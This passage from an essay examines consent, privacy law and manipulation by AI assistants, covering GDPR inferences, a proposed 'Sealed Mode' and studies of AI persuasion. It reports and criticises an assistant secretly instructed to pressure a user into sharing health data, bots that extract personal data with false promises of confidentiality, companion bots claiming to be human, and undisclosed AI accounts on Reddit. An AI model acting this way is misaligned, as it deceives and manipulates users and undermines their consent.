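The duty to obtain consent appropriately requires more care as the risk grows. Solove would accept an opt-out for low risks, but wants an opt-in for greater ones and pop-up warnings or enforced pauses for the highest. Health advertising surely belongs near the top of this scale. The provider would have to leave it off by default and ask Alice about it separately, and the request would have to mention conclusions about her that she never stated.

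It must also respect her reasonable expectations, which Solove says a sentence in a privacy notice cannot change. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were uneasy about advertisers using inferences, which is modest evidence that health advertising would fail this test. Solove's test depends on what is reasonable to expect, so a company could not pass merely because its users had become resigned to profiling and expected it.

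Loyalty is more demanding, because the company must put Alice's interests before its own. Advertising can be consistent with loyalty, since it pays for a service she gets free. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended it as a way to reach people who can't afford subscriptions, and only about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users were paying for one. But a provider can choose advertisements based only on the question a user is asking. If it also uses information about Alice's illness, it may earn more, while she bears the risk. If she would benefit from hearing about a treatment, the assistant can mention it without payment from the manufacturer.

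The last duty concerns that risk to Alice, since a colleague might see the advertisement on her screen or the label might be wrong. Solove compares the duty to food law, which lets people buy unhealthy food but not tainted food. A high risk can be reasonable if the reward is high, but better-targeted advertising is a small reward. Society could also lose if users began to censor themselves.

Health advertising would therefore probably fail the last three duties even if Alice had clicked "yes" on a clear, separate request. The same duties would easily allow the assistant to suggest a shorter email because she is feverish, or the provider to show her a railway company's advertisement when she asks about trains.

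Many cases are less clear, and Solove wants regulators to decide them one by one. Companies would have to handle data as if "walking a minefield", which Solove considers an advantage. But this approach could also lead a cautious company to drop useful features, such as remembering a user's allergies, while a company with more lawyers took the risk. Where the answer is already fairly clear, as it is for health advertising, a specific rule would protect users just as well and cause less uncertainty.

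### The case for repairing consent

In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, an invited response to Solove's article, the law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy (2024) supports the four duties but thinks Solove gives up on contract law too soon. American courts have long had to decide whether people agreed to online terms they never read, and some have developed demanding tests.

Elvy's main example is *Berkson v. Gogo*, a 2015 case in which customers of an in-flight internet company denied that they had agreed to arbitrate disputes. The court set out four questions, which Elvy proposes adapting to privacy policies. The table applies them to Alice, assuming her sign-up page had a clear "agree" button and a link to the terms.

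| Question | Alice's sign-up |
|---|---|
| Did the website make clear that she was accepting more than an offer of a service? | Yes, because the button referred to terms |
| Were the details readily available? | Partly, because she had to follow a link and search |
| Did the way she had to agree hide or play down what the terms said? | Perhaps, because one click covered everything |
| Did the company draw her attention to terms that changed the rights she would assume she had? | No, because nothing on the page mentioned health inferences |

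The court also put the burden of proof on the company. Until studies showed that average users understood what they were agreeing to, it would not presume in favour of a company that had failed to highlight unfavourable terms. Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2017 case about Uber, one held that a reasonable user would know that registering meant accepting the linked terms, whether or not he opened them.

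The stricter approach lets someone agree to some terms and not others. Alice could have agreed to let the company store her email without agreeing to health advertising. Dougherty's account of scope gives much the same result, but Elvy's has the advantage that judges already use it.

Solove would reply that a better procedure only makes fictional consent look more convincing. Evidence from cookie banners supports Solove, while Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' small trial of a warning panel gives Elvy some support. Improving the procedure probably works best when the problem is a hidden term, but larger print would not help Alice foresee what a model can infer. Elvy also wants companies to obtain meaningful consent whatever the level of risk, which would mean more consent requests.

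Elvy agrees that consent alone cannot protect people, and that the law should sometimes stop them from waiving their rights. California's privacy law already invalidates contract terms that waive the rights it grants. Both sides of the disagreement would limit what companies may ask for, but Elvy is more hopeful about the decisions still left to people.

### What happens before a patient signs

Medical research protects participants through both consent and independent review. Barocas and Nissenbaum's *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* points out that others have already examined a study before a participant sees the consent form. If the study is unusual or carries more than the normal risk, the researchers must have convinced expert peers and an ethics board that its value to the participant or to society justifies the risk. The board also reviews the form. Consent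 is therefore the last of several protections in medical research, while in privacy law it is often the only one.

This helps to explain why Dawn's consent to the asthma study seems tolerable, even though she gave up on the form within two minutes. A board had presumably ruled out the worst things that could have been in it. No independent reviewer did this for Alice. A board can also consider people who can't protect themselves by refusing, because a company draws conclusions about them from what other users disclose.

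The comparison with a medical ethics board is weaker in practice. A medical trial has a fixed plan, but a company may change its assistant every week, and a board could not approve each change. It could instead review a type of use, such as advertising based on inferred illness, and review it again if the company wanted to extend it. The GDPR already requires companies to do something similar by assessing the impact on people before they start processing personal data in a way that is likely to put those people at high risk, such as processing health data on a large scale. But the company carries out this assessment itself, and must consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain after its safeguards. An ethics board can refuse permission, and its members are not supposed to have a stake in the study.

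### Whether inferences are personal or sensitive data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a conclusion about Alice's health that a company attaches to her account is her personal data, whether or not she supplied it. Health data, like data on religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, have special protection, and the regulation bans processing them unless an exception applies. "Legitimate interest", which developers often cite for training on chats, is not one of the exceptions, so a company that wants to target ads based on illness would realistically need explicit consent.

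But are Alice's remarks about a fever and train seats health data before anyone has drawn the conclusion? The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on the meaning of EU law, dealt with a similar question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could use it to work out the official's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data. The GDPR protects data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The court rejected the argument that "concerning" requires a more direct link, because the regulation's own definition of health data uses the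 word "reveal" and a narrow reading would undermine the protection.

Later cases extended the principle. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive Data Under the CJEU's Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, reports that in a case about Meta, the court considered it irrelevant whether a company intended to process sensitive data or whether the information revealed was accurate. A false conclusion that Alice is ill therefore gets the same protection as a true one. In 2024 the court treated orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else.

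In July 2026, the CJEU confirmed the test in *Case C-474/24* and illustrated its limits. Four athletes objected to Austrian rules under which anti-doping bodies published their names and bans online. The court held that data are health data if someone could use them to reveal a person's state of health by "collation or deduction". An athlete's name, offence and ban do not normally meet this test, and even the name of the banned substance is generally not enough. But the substance may count when combined with other information, such as that the athlete took it for a particular medical condition.

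Alice's case is similar because her two remarks reveal much more together than apart. If the combination counts as health data, a company that stores ordinary chats for years may be holding such data about a large share of its users. The court has not said how likely a conclusion must be, so 62% may or may not be enough. Under a very broad reading, companies would need explicit consent to keep almost any conversation, and users would face more of the requests they already ignore.

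This case law has survived the Digital Omnibus so far. The European Commission dropped a planned change to the definition of sensitive data from its final proposal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Member state governments then removed a narrower definition of personal data from their compromise text, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The Commission did propose an exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported it. But a company that infers illnesses to sell advertising could hardly call the data incidental.

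In all these cases explicit consent can lift the ban, so users may be able to waive even the GDPR's strictest protection with a click. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. As Christakis points out, it forbids advertisements that rely on profiling with sensitive data, whatever the user has agreed to. This ban applies to online platforms, and a chatbot may not legally count as one.

California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who request their data are entitled to see these inferences, even those drawn from public sources, but that the business need not reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. So if the company has stored "chronic illness" in a profile of Alice, she can ask to see it.

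The Act also gives people a right to limit how companies use sensitive information, including health information. This right applies only when a company handles the information in order to infer characteristics about someone. The CJEU, by contrast, disregards the company's intent. The bigger difference is that an EU company needs an exception before it may use Alice's health data at all, while a Californian company may often use it until she objects.

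### A right to reasonable inferences

A company may be wrong to draw an inference about someone even if that inference is classified as personal data. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford, argues that European law gives people much less control over conclusions drawn about them than over the data they provide. A person can correct a wrong address, for example, but it is unclear how she could correct a prediction or an opinion.

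Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation, and are also either hard to verify or used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person the inference is about could then challenge it if she considered it unreasonable.

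A company would struggle to justify its conclusion about Alice on any of these points. It would have to defend using a travel question as medical evidence, treating illness as relevant to advertising, and relying on a method that was wrong about more than a third of the people it labelled in the worked example. The first two requirements matter most, because a better model could meet the third. A company required only to be accurate might even collect more information about her health.

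The right remains a proposal, and neither the GDPR nor California's law requires companies to justify inferences in this way. EU law has moved a little closer. In a February 2025 case about an Austrian credit assessment, the CJEU held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. This applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a phone contract. Choosing an advertisement will rarely have such effects, so Alice would probably get no explanation.

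### Sealed Mode

Legal duties depend on someone noticing when a company breaks them. Christakis proposes building some of the limits into the product, in a separate part of the assistant called Sealed Mode. A user might open it by choosing "Health & Wellbeing — Sealed". The provider could not train on these conversations or use them for advertising, even elsewhere in the service. It would delete them quickly and would not pick them at random for human review. With the user's permission, the assistant could keep a profile of her conditions, medicines and allergies. She could view and delete this profile, and the ordinary assistant could not use it.

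Existing "temporary" chats stay out of a user's history and usually out of training, but the AI can't use information from them in later conversations, even when it would help, and providers rarely promise that employees can't read them. Sealed Mode would use encryption and secure hardware so that fewer people could read a conversation. Apple and Meta already run AI features on secure hardware for large numbers of consumers. Apple says its system keeps nothing after processing a request, and Meta says even WhatsApp cannot read the messages its system handles.

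To offer Sealed Mode, providers would have to pay for the engineering and give up the conversations as training data. Christakis accepts that it might also make the assistant slower, limit its features or sometimes give worse answers. The direct loss of advertising income may be small. OpenAI's early test reportedly charged advertisers $60 per thousand views, or six cents per view, and OpenAI already kept advertisements away from health topics. Providers would lose more by being unable to use what they learn about someone's health to choose advertisements elsewhere.

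Safety monitoring is a harder problem. Christakis would still allow automated checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm, and human review in exceptional cases. The people most likely to set off these checks are in crisis and may have the greatest need for confidentiality. The exception could also last a long time. In its ordinary service, Anthropic keeps conversations for two years if its safety systems flag them, and keeps the systems' scores for seven. A sealed service would need much shorter periods, or would at least have to tell users plainly when their conversations are no longer sealed.

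Sealed Mode would be less convenient than the ordinary assistant. To stop people from using it to hide abuse, the assistant would refuse or redirect requests unrelated to health. Alice's email is about both her health and her job, so it might not qualify. She would almost certainly ask about train seats in the ordinary assistant, because it would not occur to her that the question was medical. Sealed Mode would therefore protect what she knows is sensitive, but not the harmless-looking remarks from which a model can infer the same thing. Opening Sealed Mode is also evidence that she has a health concern, so the provider would have to protect the record of her visits as well as their content.

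These problems are a reason for strict limits on the ordinary assistant too, with Sealed Mode as an additional protection. Sealed Mode is still useful, because someone who wants to discuss a diagnosis needs a safe place to do so, and a company can't misuse a conversation it has deleted. Christakis has not built or tested the system, and stresses that independent experts must be able to verify its protections, since users would otherwise have only the company's word for them.

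### Users who know what they are agreeing to

Ben has diabetes and works in advertising, so he knows what his assistant can infer about him and what his provider does with it. He can't afford a subscription, and he would happily let the company use his illness to show him offers for glucose monitors if this kept the service free. His consent is as informed as anyone's could be. If a fixed duty makes it invalid, he loses the right to make a decision about his own information in order to protect people who understand less. The burden also falls mainly on people like Ben, because richer users can pay for an assistant without advertisements.

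Solove can answer that the duties limit murky consent, and Ben's consent isn't murky. A company that obtains real consent may depart from what people reasonably expect, though Solove thinks this will be difficult. It is difficult because the company sees the same click from Ben as from Alice. The company could tell them apart more easily if it ignored what it had inferred and used only what people chose to enter on an advertising page. Ben could type "diabetes" there, and Alice, who doesn't want to discuss her illness with advertisers, would leave the page blank. This would respect most of what Ben wants without testing how much he knows.

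Another reply is that product safety law restricts sellers while leaving buyers a wide choice. Drug regulators keep products off the market if their benefits do not outweigh their risks, but patients can still choose drugs with serious side effects. Vehicles must meet safety standards, yet people can buy motorcycles, which are much more dangerous than cars. Similarly, Ben could tell anyone he liked about his diabetes, and only the company's use of that information would be restricted. This reply has limits, because banning the sale of a product also stops people from buying it.

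Solove is not entirely consistent about how strict the duties should be. At one point Solove treats murky consent as invalid whenever it is "a bad deal for people", but elsewhere allows people to take risks that are merely disadvantageous, noting that lotteries are popular. The more lenient standard is better. A lottery ticket is a bad deal on average, yet few people want to ban adults from buying one. This standard would let Ben accept irritating advertisements or a poor bargain, and would override his choice only when the risk was out of proportion to anything he could gain.

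Some limits should apply even to Ben, because his choice would also harm other people. If he let the company sell his health profile to employers, for example, his understanding of the deal would not help job applicants who refused to share theirs. The case for overriding him is much weaker when he alone bears the risk and has asked for his data to be used that way. In such cases, an absolute ban like the one in the Digital Services Act may go too far.

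## When the assistant influences the user's choice

Ben's agreement to health advertising is meaningful because he made up his own mind. Suppose instead that his assistant had inferred that he worried about money. For a month before he agreed, whenever he mentioned a bill, it remarked that people who share more about themselves can keep using the service free. The company had told it to do this and to keep the instruction secret. Ben would still understand what he was agreeing to and could still refuse, but the company would have helped produce the decision that gave it permission.

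### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, compare it with persuasion and coercion through the example of a manager who wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that summer evenings bring in more customers, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because she openly gives them reasons and leaves the choice to them. If she puts a gun to their heads, she is coercing them, because she leaves them no acceptable alternative, though they know why they are giving in. If she threatens to fire them when she has no power to, she is manipulating them, because they decide without knowing what is really influencing them.

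Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation is hidden influence, which need not involve lies or leave anyone worse off. In one example, you want to drink less, and your friends secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol. The articles are accurate and you stay sober, but your friends have still manipulated you. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The assistant's campaign fits this definition because it is secret and targets Ben's worry about money.

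Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Anne Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation, which would include a companion bot that pleads with a lonely user not to log off. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who sees the guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for a bad reason, which makes it persuasion. That division seems too simple, because a lonely user may see exactly what the bot is doing and still be swayed. The disagreement matters for consent because telling people about an influence can stop it from being secret but may do little about the loneliness that makes them susceptible to it.

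### When manipulation makes consent invalid

Manipulation rarely takes away all of a person's control, as Susser and colleagues acknowledge, so it would go too far to say that any trace of it voids consent. Dougherty's account suggests a more moderate test, under which people can't rely on consent that resulted from their own failure to help the other person decide. If Ben would have refused had he known about the campaign, his consent is void. If he would have agreed anyway, his consent is only tainted. He has given permission, but he has a complaint about how the company treated him, and his "yes" is weaker evidence of what he wants. Solove's weak, revocable permission suits this second case well.

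Bromwich and Millum would probably be stricter. The company knew it was steering Ben and hid this relevant fact from him. On their account, that is illegitimate control whether or not the fact would have changed his mind.

Dougherty's test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what Ben would have done otherwise. Susser and colleagues face a similar problem because they count an attempt at manipulation as manipulation only if it succeeds. They therefore focus on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. A company that uses such a practice should carry the burden of proof. It could meet that burden by telling Ben what it did and asking him again.

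### Drawing out personal information

An assistant can also influence what people tell it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised trial in which 502 people each chatted with one bot about whatever they liked. Some got an ordinary bot, and the rest got one designed to collect personal information in one of three ways. The blunt bot just asked for it. The helpful bot dealt with the user's request first and then asked. The caring bot also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

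More than 90% of the people who talked to the collecting bots disclosed something, but only 24% did so when the researchers offered a more personal chat in return for filling in an optional form. The blunt bot and the helpful bot collected the most, but people thought they asked for too much and more often admitted giving them false answers. The caring bot collected less than these two but clearly more than the ordinary bot. People trusted it as much as the ordinary bot and were just as unlikely to report lying to it.

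The caring bot is the greatest threat to consent, even though it collected the least information of the three. People who talked to the blunt bot noticed what it was doing and could protect themselves, if only by making things up. The caring bot gave people less reason to be on guard. If its owner wanted the information for other purposes, its promise of confidentiality would also be a lie, and Alice would have decided to tell it about her fever based on that lie.

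The trial probably overstates how much people would reveal in ordinary life, because participants were being paid to chat for a university study. The details they revealed were also mostly mild. Age, hobbies and country were the most common, while health and income came up much less often. This is compatible with *Hoovered up as a data point*, a survey of 211 British chatbot users by Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues. Respondents were generally reluctant to share sensitive information, though many found it hard to hold back details and still get useful answers.

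### Companions that claim to be human

A bot can encourage trust more directly by claiming to be a person. In November 2026, Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companion bots, which are offered as friends or partners, whether they were human. A Nastia bot said it was "fully flesh and blood", and a Nomi bot said it definitely thought it was human. Bots on Character.AI and Kindroid also said yes, while Pi and another Nastia bot said no.

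These are one person's screenshots of a handful of chats, so they show that such claims occur but not how often. Some of the bots were playing characters, including Oscar Wilde and two self-described time travelers. A user who has chosen to talk to Oscar Wilde is unlikely to be misled when the bot asks for better champagne. The "flesh and blood" answer is harder to excuse, because nothing in the exchange marked it as fiction.

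If Alice believes such a claim, she has agreed to confide in a person, but no person is receiving her information. Communication has failed, as it did between Vincent and the doctor with the large needle, so the company does not have her permission to keep what she said.

Most users know they are talking to software but may still come to feel close to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. Closeness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. During a pilot, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers changed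 its instructions to prevent this.

For Susser and colleagues, manipulation must be intended as a hidden influence, so closeness that simply develops with use does not qualify. A company would be using that closeness to manipulate if it waited until a user was attached to the bot and then had the bot ask for more data. Closeness also makes later changes harder to accept. Phillips points out that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and that someone may now buy its users' conversations, though the people who confided in a character did not choose the buyer.

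### How well assistants persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a short text conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. When the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either the canvassers or Claude.

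In the same series of experiments, AI also changed political opinions more than champion debaters did, apparently because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were barely able to identify which persuaders were making things up.

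Few people can weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. A company that knows this and uses the number of claims to win their agreement is exploiting a limit of their judgement. That would count as manipulation on a broad definition, even though it looks like persuasion because the user can read all the AI's reasons.

Secret persuasion in everyday use was much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used the ordinary version, and 632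 of these then had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question measure did detect a slight effect. The covert effect was smaller partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the covert group never encountered it. The covert arguments were also brief, and the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which favoured it. But even people whose covert assistant had a chance to raise the subject in the last day before the survey moved less than a third as far as those who had the open conversation.

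These results are less reassuring about consent to data use than about secret political campaigns. An assistant has to wait for a user to mention jobs or taxes before it can slip in a remark about basic income, but a company can ask the user to turn on a setting whenever it likes. The company also needs to succeed only once, because the setting stays on.

### Using inferences to steer

Ben's assistant chose its approach from what it had inferred about him. There is little evidence that this makes an argument much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Some models had information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. Personalizing the arguments in this way moved opinions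 by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and by no more than 1 point with any method. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

Other evidence on personalisation is thin or mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both, so a company that uses inferences about people to steer them may do worse than it would with a generic appeal when those inferences are wrong.

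Most of this research tailors arguments to fairly stable facts about a person. Knowing someone's state at a given moment might be more powerful. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people debated a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. The chatbot received these measurements in half of the conversations, and participants did not know during their first two conversations that it could. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%).

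With 24 participants, the true difference could be much larger or smaller. The cause is also unclear. When the chatbot received the measurements, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the instructions might explain some of the effect. The chatbot also asked fewer questions in these conversations, and a more assertive style may have been enough to produce the difference.

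None of these experiments tested what happened to Ben, whose assistant used a month of messages to decide when and how to press him. Companies have shown some interest in such timing. According to a 2017 newspaper report on a leaked Facebook document, the company could work out when teenagers felt anxious, stupid or a failure. Facebook denied offering this to advertisers for targeting.

### Whether disclosure protects people

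Disclosure is the obvious remedy if secrecy is what makes an influence manipulative. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this remedy with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The table's last column gives the share of books participants named as promoted that had actually been promoted, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

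| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search results listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| A chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot argued for them and hid its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

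The share fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the purpose made the chatbot less effective, presumably because it had to persuade less forcefully, but its rate was still nearly twice the search page's.

Salvi and colleagues also came close to telling people what had happened and asking them again. Participants could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups where a chatbot had argued for sponsored books, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept their book therefore kept it again, which suggests that the persuasion made more choices questionable than it invalidated. But the alternative was a dollar, so someone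 who would have preferred a different book might still have kept this one. The chatbot may also have created the enthusiasm that led people to keep it.

Labeling a chatbot's content as AI-generated reduced its influence only when users also saw the chatbot's instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, the chatbot raised support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated, support rose about the same amount, by 13.1 points. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

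The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without the label, 98% to 99% said so. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure users know this, so the law now guarantees the less useful disclosure. A "Sponsored" label is more informative, but it shows only that someone has paid, not how the chatbot is trying to persuade the shopper. The two experiments also differ in other ways, since choosing a book matters less to most people than a political opinion, and many shoppers may not mind a paid recommendation.

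To make Ben's consent meaningful, his company would therefore have to tell him that it wants his health data for advertising and has instructed the assistant to encourage him to agree. Telling him only that he is talking to an AI would not be enough. He might still agree, just as many participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group still changed their minds, but he could then treat the assistant's remarks as a sales pitch.

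### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. For several months they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts did not reveal that they were run by AI. Some invented personal histories, and one posed as a rape survivor. For some replies, a model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results.

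In the researchers' defence, everyone who posted an opinion there had asked for someone to change it, and telling them about the AI might have altered how they responded. But what they had agreed to depends on what they could reasonably expect. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, which is strong evidence that users were inviting arguments from other people. People who ask for a good argument aren't agreeing to false testimony about rape, or to a hidden profile that helps a stranger choose what to tell them.

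### Agreeing in advance to be persuaded

Velez and colleagues asked participants for consent and told them that they might encounter persuasive information, but not what it would be about, because that would have spoiled the experiment. This was probably enough, since the study was limited in length and concerned a policy question, and two universities' ethics offices had looked at it. The same sentence in a company's terms would permit far too much, because it would cover persuasion on any subject, on behalf of anyone who paid, for as long as the user kept her account.

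People can consent to hidden influence because they can know the plan without knowing each step. Suppose Alice wants to break her habit of working while ill. She tells her assistant to discourage her whenever it sees a good opportunity, without saying that it is doing so. When it later mentions how slowly a colleague recovered, she may not realise why. Yet the assistant is serving a purpose she chose, much as your friends would be if you had asked them to send you articles about alcohol. Research ethicists use a similar idea, authorised deception, in which participants learn beforehand that a study will mislead them about something and decide whether to accept that.

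Such an agreement is valid only if Alice knows what the assistant will try to get her to do and whose interests this serves. She should also know whether it may use what it has inferred about her, since she might welcome arguments about rest but not ones that play on her fear of chronic illness. The agreement does not cover false claims unless she has accepted those too. Disclosure this specific might make the assistant less persuasive, as it did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. But Alice chose the goal herself, so she has less reason to resist it than their participants, who had not chosen the chatbot's goal.

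Alice must also be able to end the arrangement without the assistant trying to dissuade her. Otherwise, her continued agreement would show only that the persuasion was working. Her approval after the fact has the same weakness, because the persuasion may itself have made her glad to have been persuaded.

This limits what Ben can agree to. He can let his assistant recommend products for money, provided it tells him when it does. He could even ask it to make the best case for sharing his health data, and then decide. But he cannot meaningfully give the company general permission to influence him in secret until he shares more, because the company would then be partly responsible for each new "yes".

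## How an assistant can respect a user's autonomy in conversation

An assistant can affect its user's decisions even without secret instructions like those given to Ben's assistant. Whenever it infers something she did not say, it must decide what to do with the inference. If it acts on the inference without telling her, it acts without her permission. If it asks her every time, she will soon give its questions as little attention as she gives cookie banners. If it ignores everything she did not spell out, it may give her advice that an attentive friend would have known to avoid.

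Take Clara, who mostly uses her assistant for cooking. Within a few days, she asks whether smoked salmon is safe to eat cold, why coffee has started to smell unpleasant, and whether it is normal to fall asleep at eight in the evening. She then asks for a week of dinners that will give her more energy. The assistant can infer that she may be pregnant, which matters for the dinners because doctors advise pregnant women not to eat liver.

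### Four things to do with an inference

Suppose an assistant planning a menu for Clara infers that she may be pregnant. It could leave liver off the menu without mentioning the inference. It could leave liver off and tell her why. It could ask whether she is pregnant before it plans anything. Or it could set the inference aside and write the menu it would write for anyone.

| | Use it silently | Mention it | Ask about it | Set it aside |
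|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for the task | Makes the menu safer if the guess is right | Makes the menu safer and explains it | Settles what the menu should contain | May put unsafe food on the menu |
| Sensitivity | Spares her an awkward remark but hides the conclusion | Confronts her with something she did not say | Confronts her too, though more gently | Leaves the subject to her |
| Chance of error | She cannot correct a mistake she does not see | She can correct it | She can correct it before it matters | A wrong guess has no effect |
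| Reversibility | She can change the menu if she notices | The assistant cannot unsay it | The assistant cannot unsay it | The assistant can raise it later, unless she has already eaten the food |
| Who else would learn of it | Perhaps someone who notices what is missing | Anyone who sees the conversation | Anyone who sees the conversation | Nobody new |

Silent use looks attractive because leaving out one food seems to cost so little. Let *p* be the probability that Clara is pregnant, *B* the benefit of leaving out liver if she is, and *C* the cost of leaving it out if she is not. Leaving it out does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or in other words when

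*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If acting on a correct guess would help 50 times as much as acting on a wrong one would hurt (an invented figure), the assistant could act when it is only about 2% confident (1/51). It would need to be about 83% confident (5/6) to congratulate her if a wrong guess would hurt five times as much as a right one would please.

The assistant doesn't know *C*. Clara may be tired because she lacks iron, and liver is one of the richest sources of it. In that case, the assistant would have removed one of the most useful foods from her menu without her knowing.

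Mentioning the inference would let her correct it, but it could also upset her. When Monteiro and colleagues' research tool inferred that one woman might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." A remark about pregnancy could be much more painful for someone who has just had a miscarriage. Participants in that study gave low comfort ratings to 22 inferences they considered inaccurate and 15 they considered accurate. They wanted to correct the inaccurate ones, and one participant wished she could reply "chat, you're wrong". For the accurate ones, they more often wanted to restrict who could use them. If an assistant uses an inference without mentioning it, people have no occasion to correct it or restrict its use.

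Stating the relevant fact and letting the user apply it is often better than any of the four responses. The assistant could include liver and add that it is rich in iron but that doctors advise against it during pregnancy. Clara can act on this without telling the assistant whether she is pregnant. This approach still makes some use of the inference, because no menu could carry a warning for every condition a reader might have, and the inference helps the assistant choose which warning to include. If the assistant adds the warning only for women it suspects are pregnant, the warning is evidence of that suspicion. Adding the same warning to every menu with liver would reveal less.

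Sometimes an assistant needs to ask about a user's circumstances as well as give general facts. Suppose Clara asks how to take isotretinoin, an acne medicine that can cause severe, permanent birth defects. Because of that risk, and because doctors ask about pregnancy before they prescribe it, the assistant should ask too. She is unlikely to find the question intrusive, because anyone in her position would be asked the same thing.

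If an assistant infers that a user may be pregnant and she asks for help with an email to postpone a work trip, it should not use that inference. The email doesn't need a reason, and a hint about her health would reach her employer. The assistant should also keep the inference out of a shopping list she shares with her family. Adding prenatal vitamins could reveal a pregnancy to the household, or start a false rumour.

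### Two senses of autonomy

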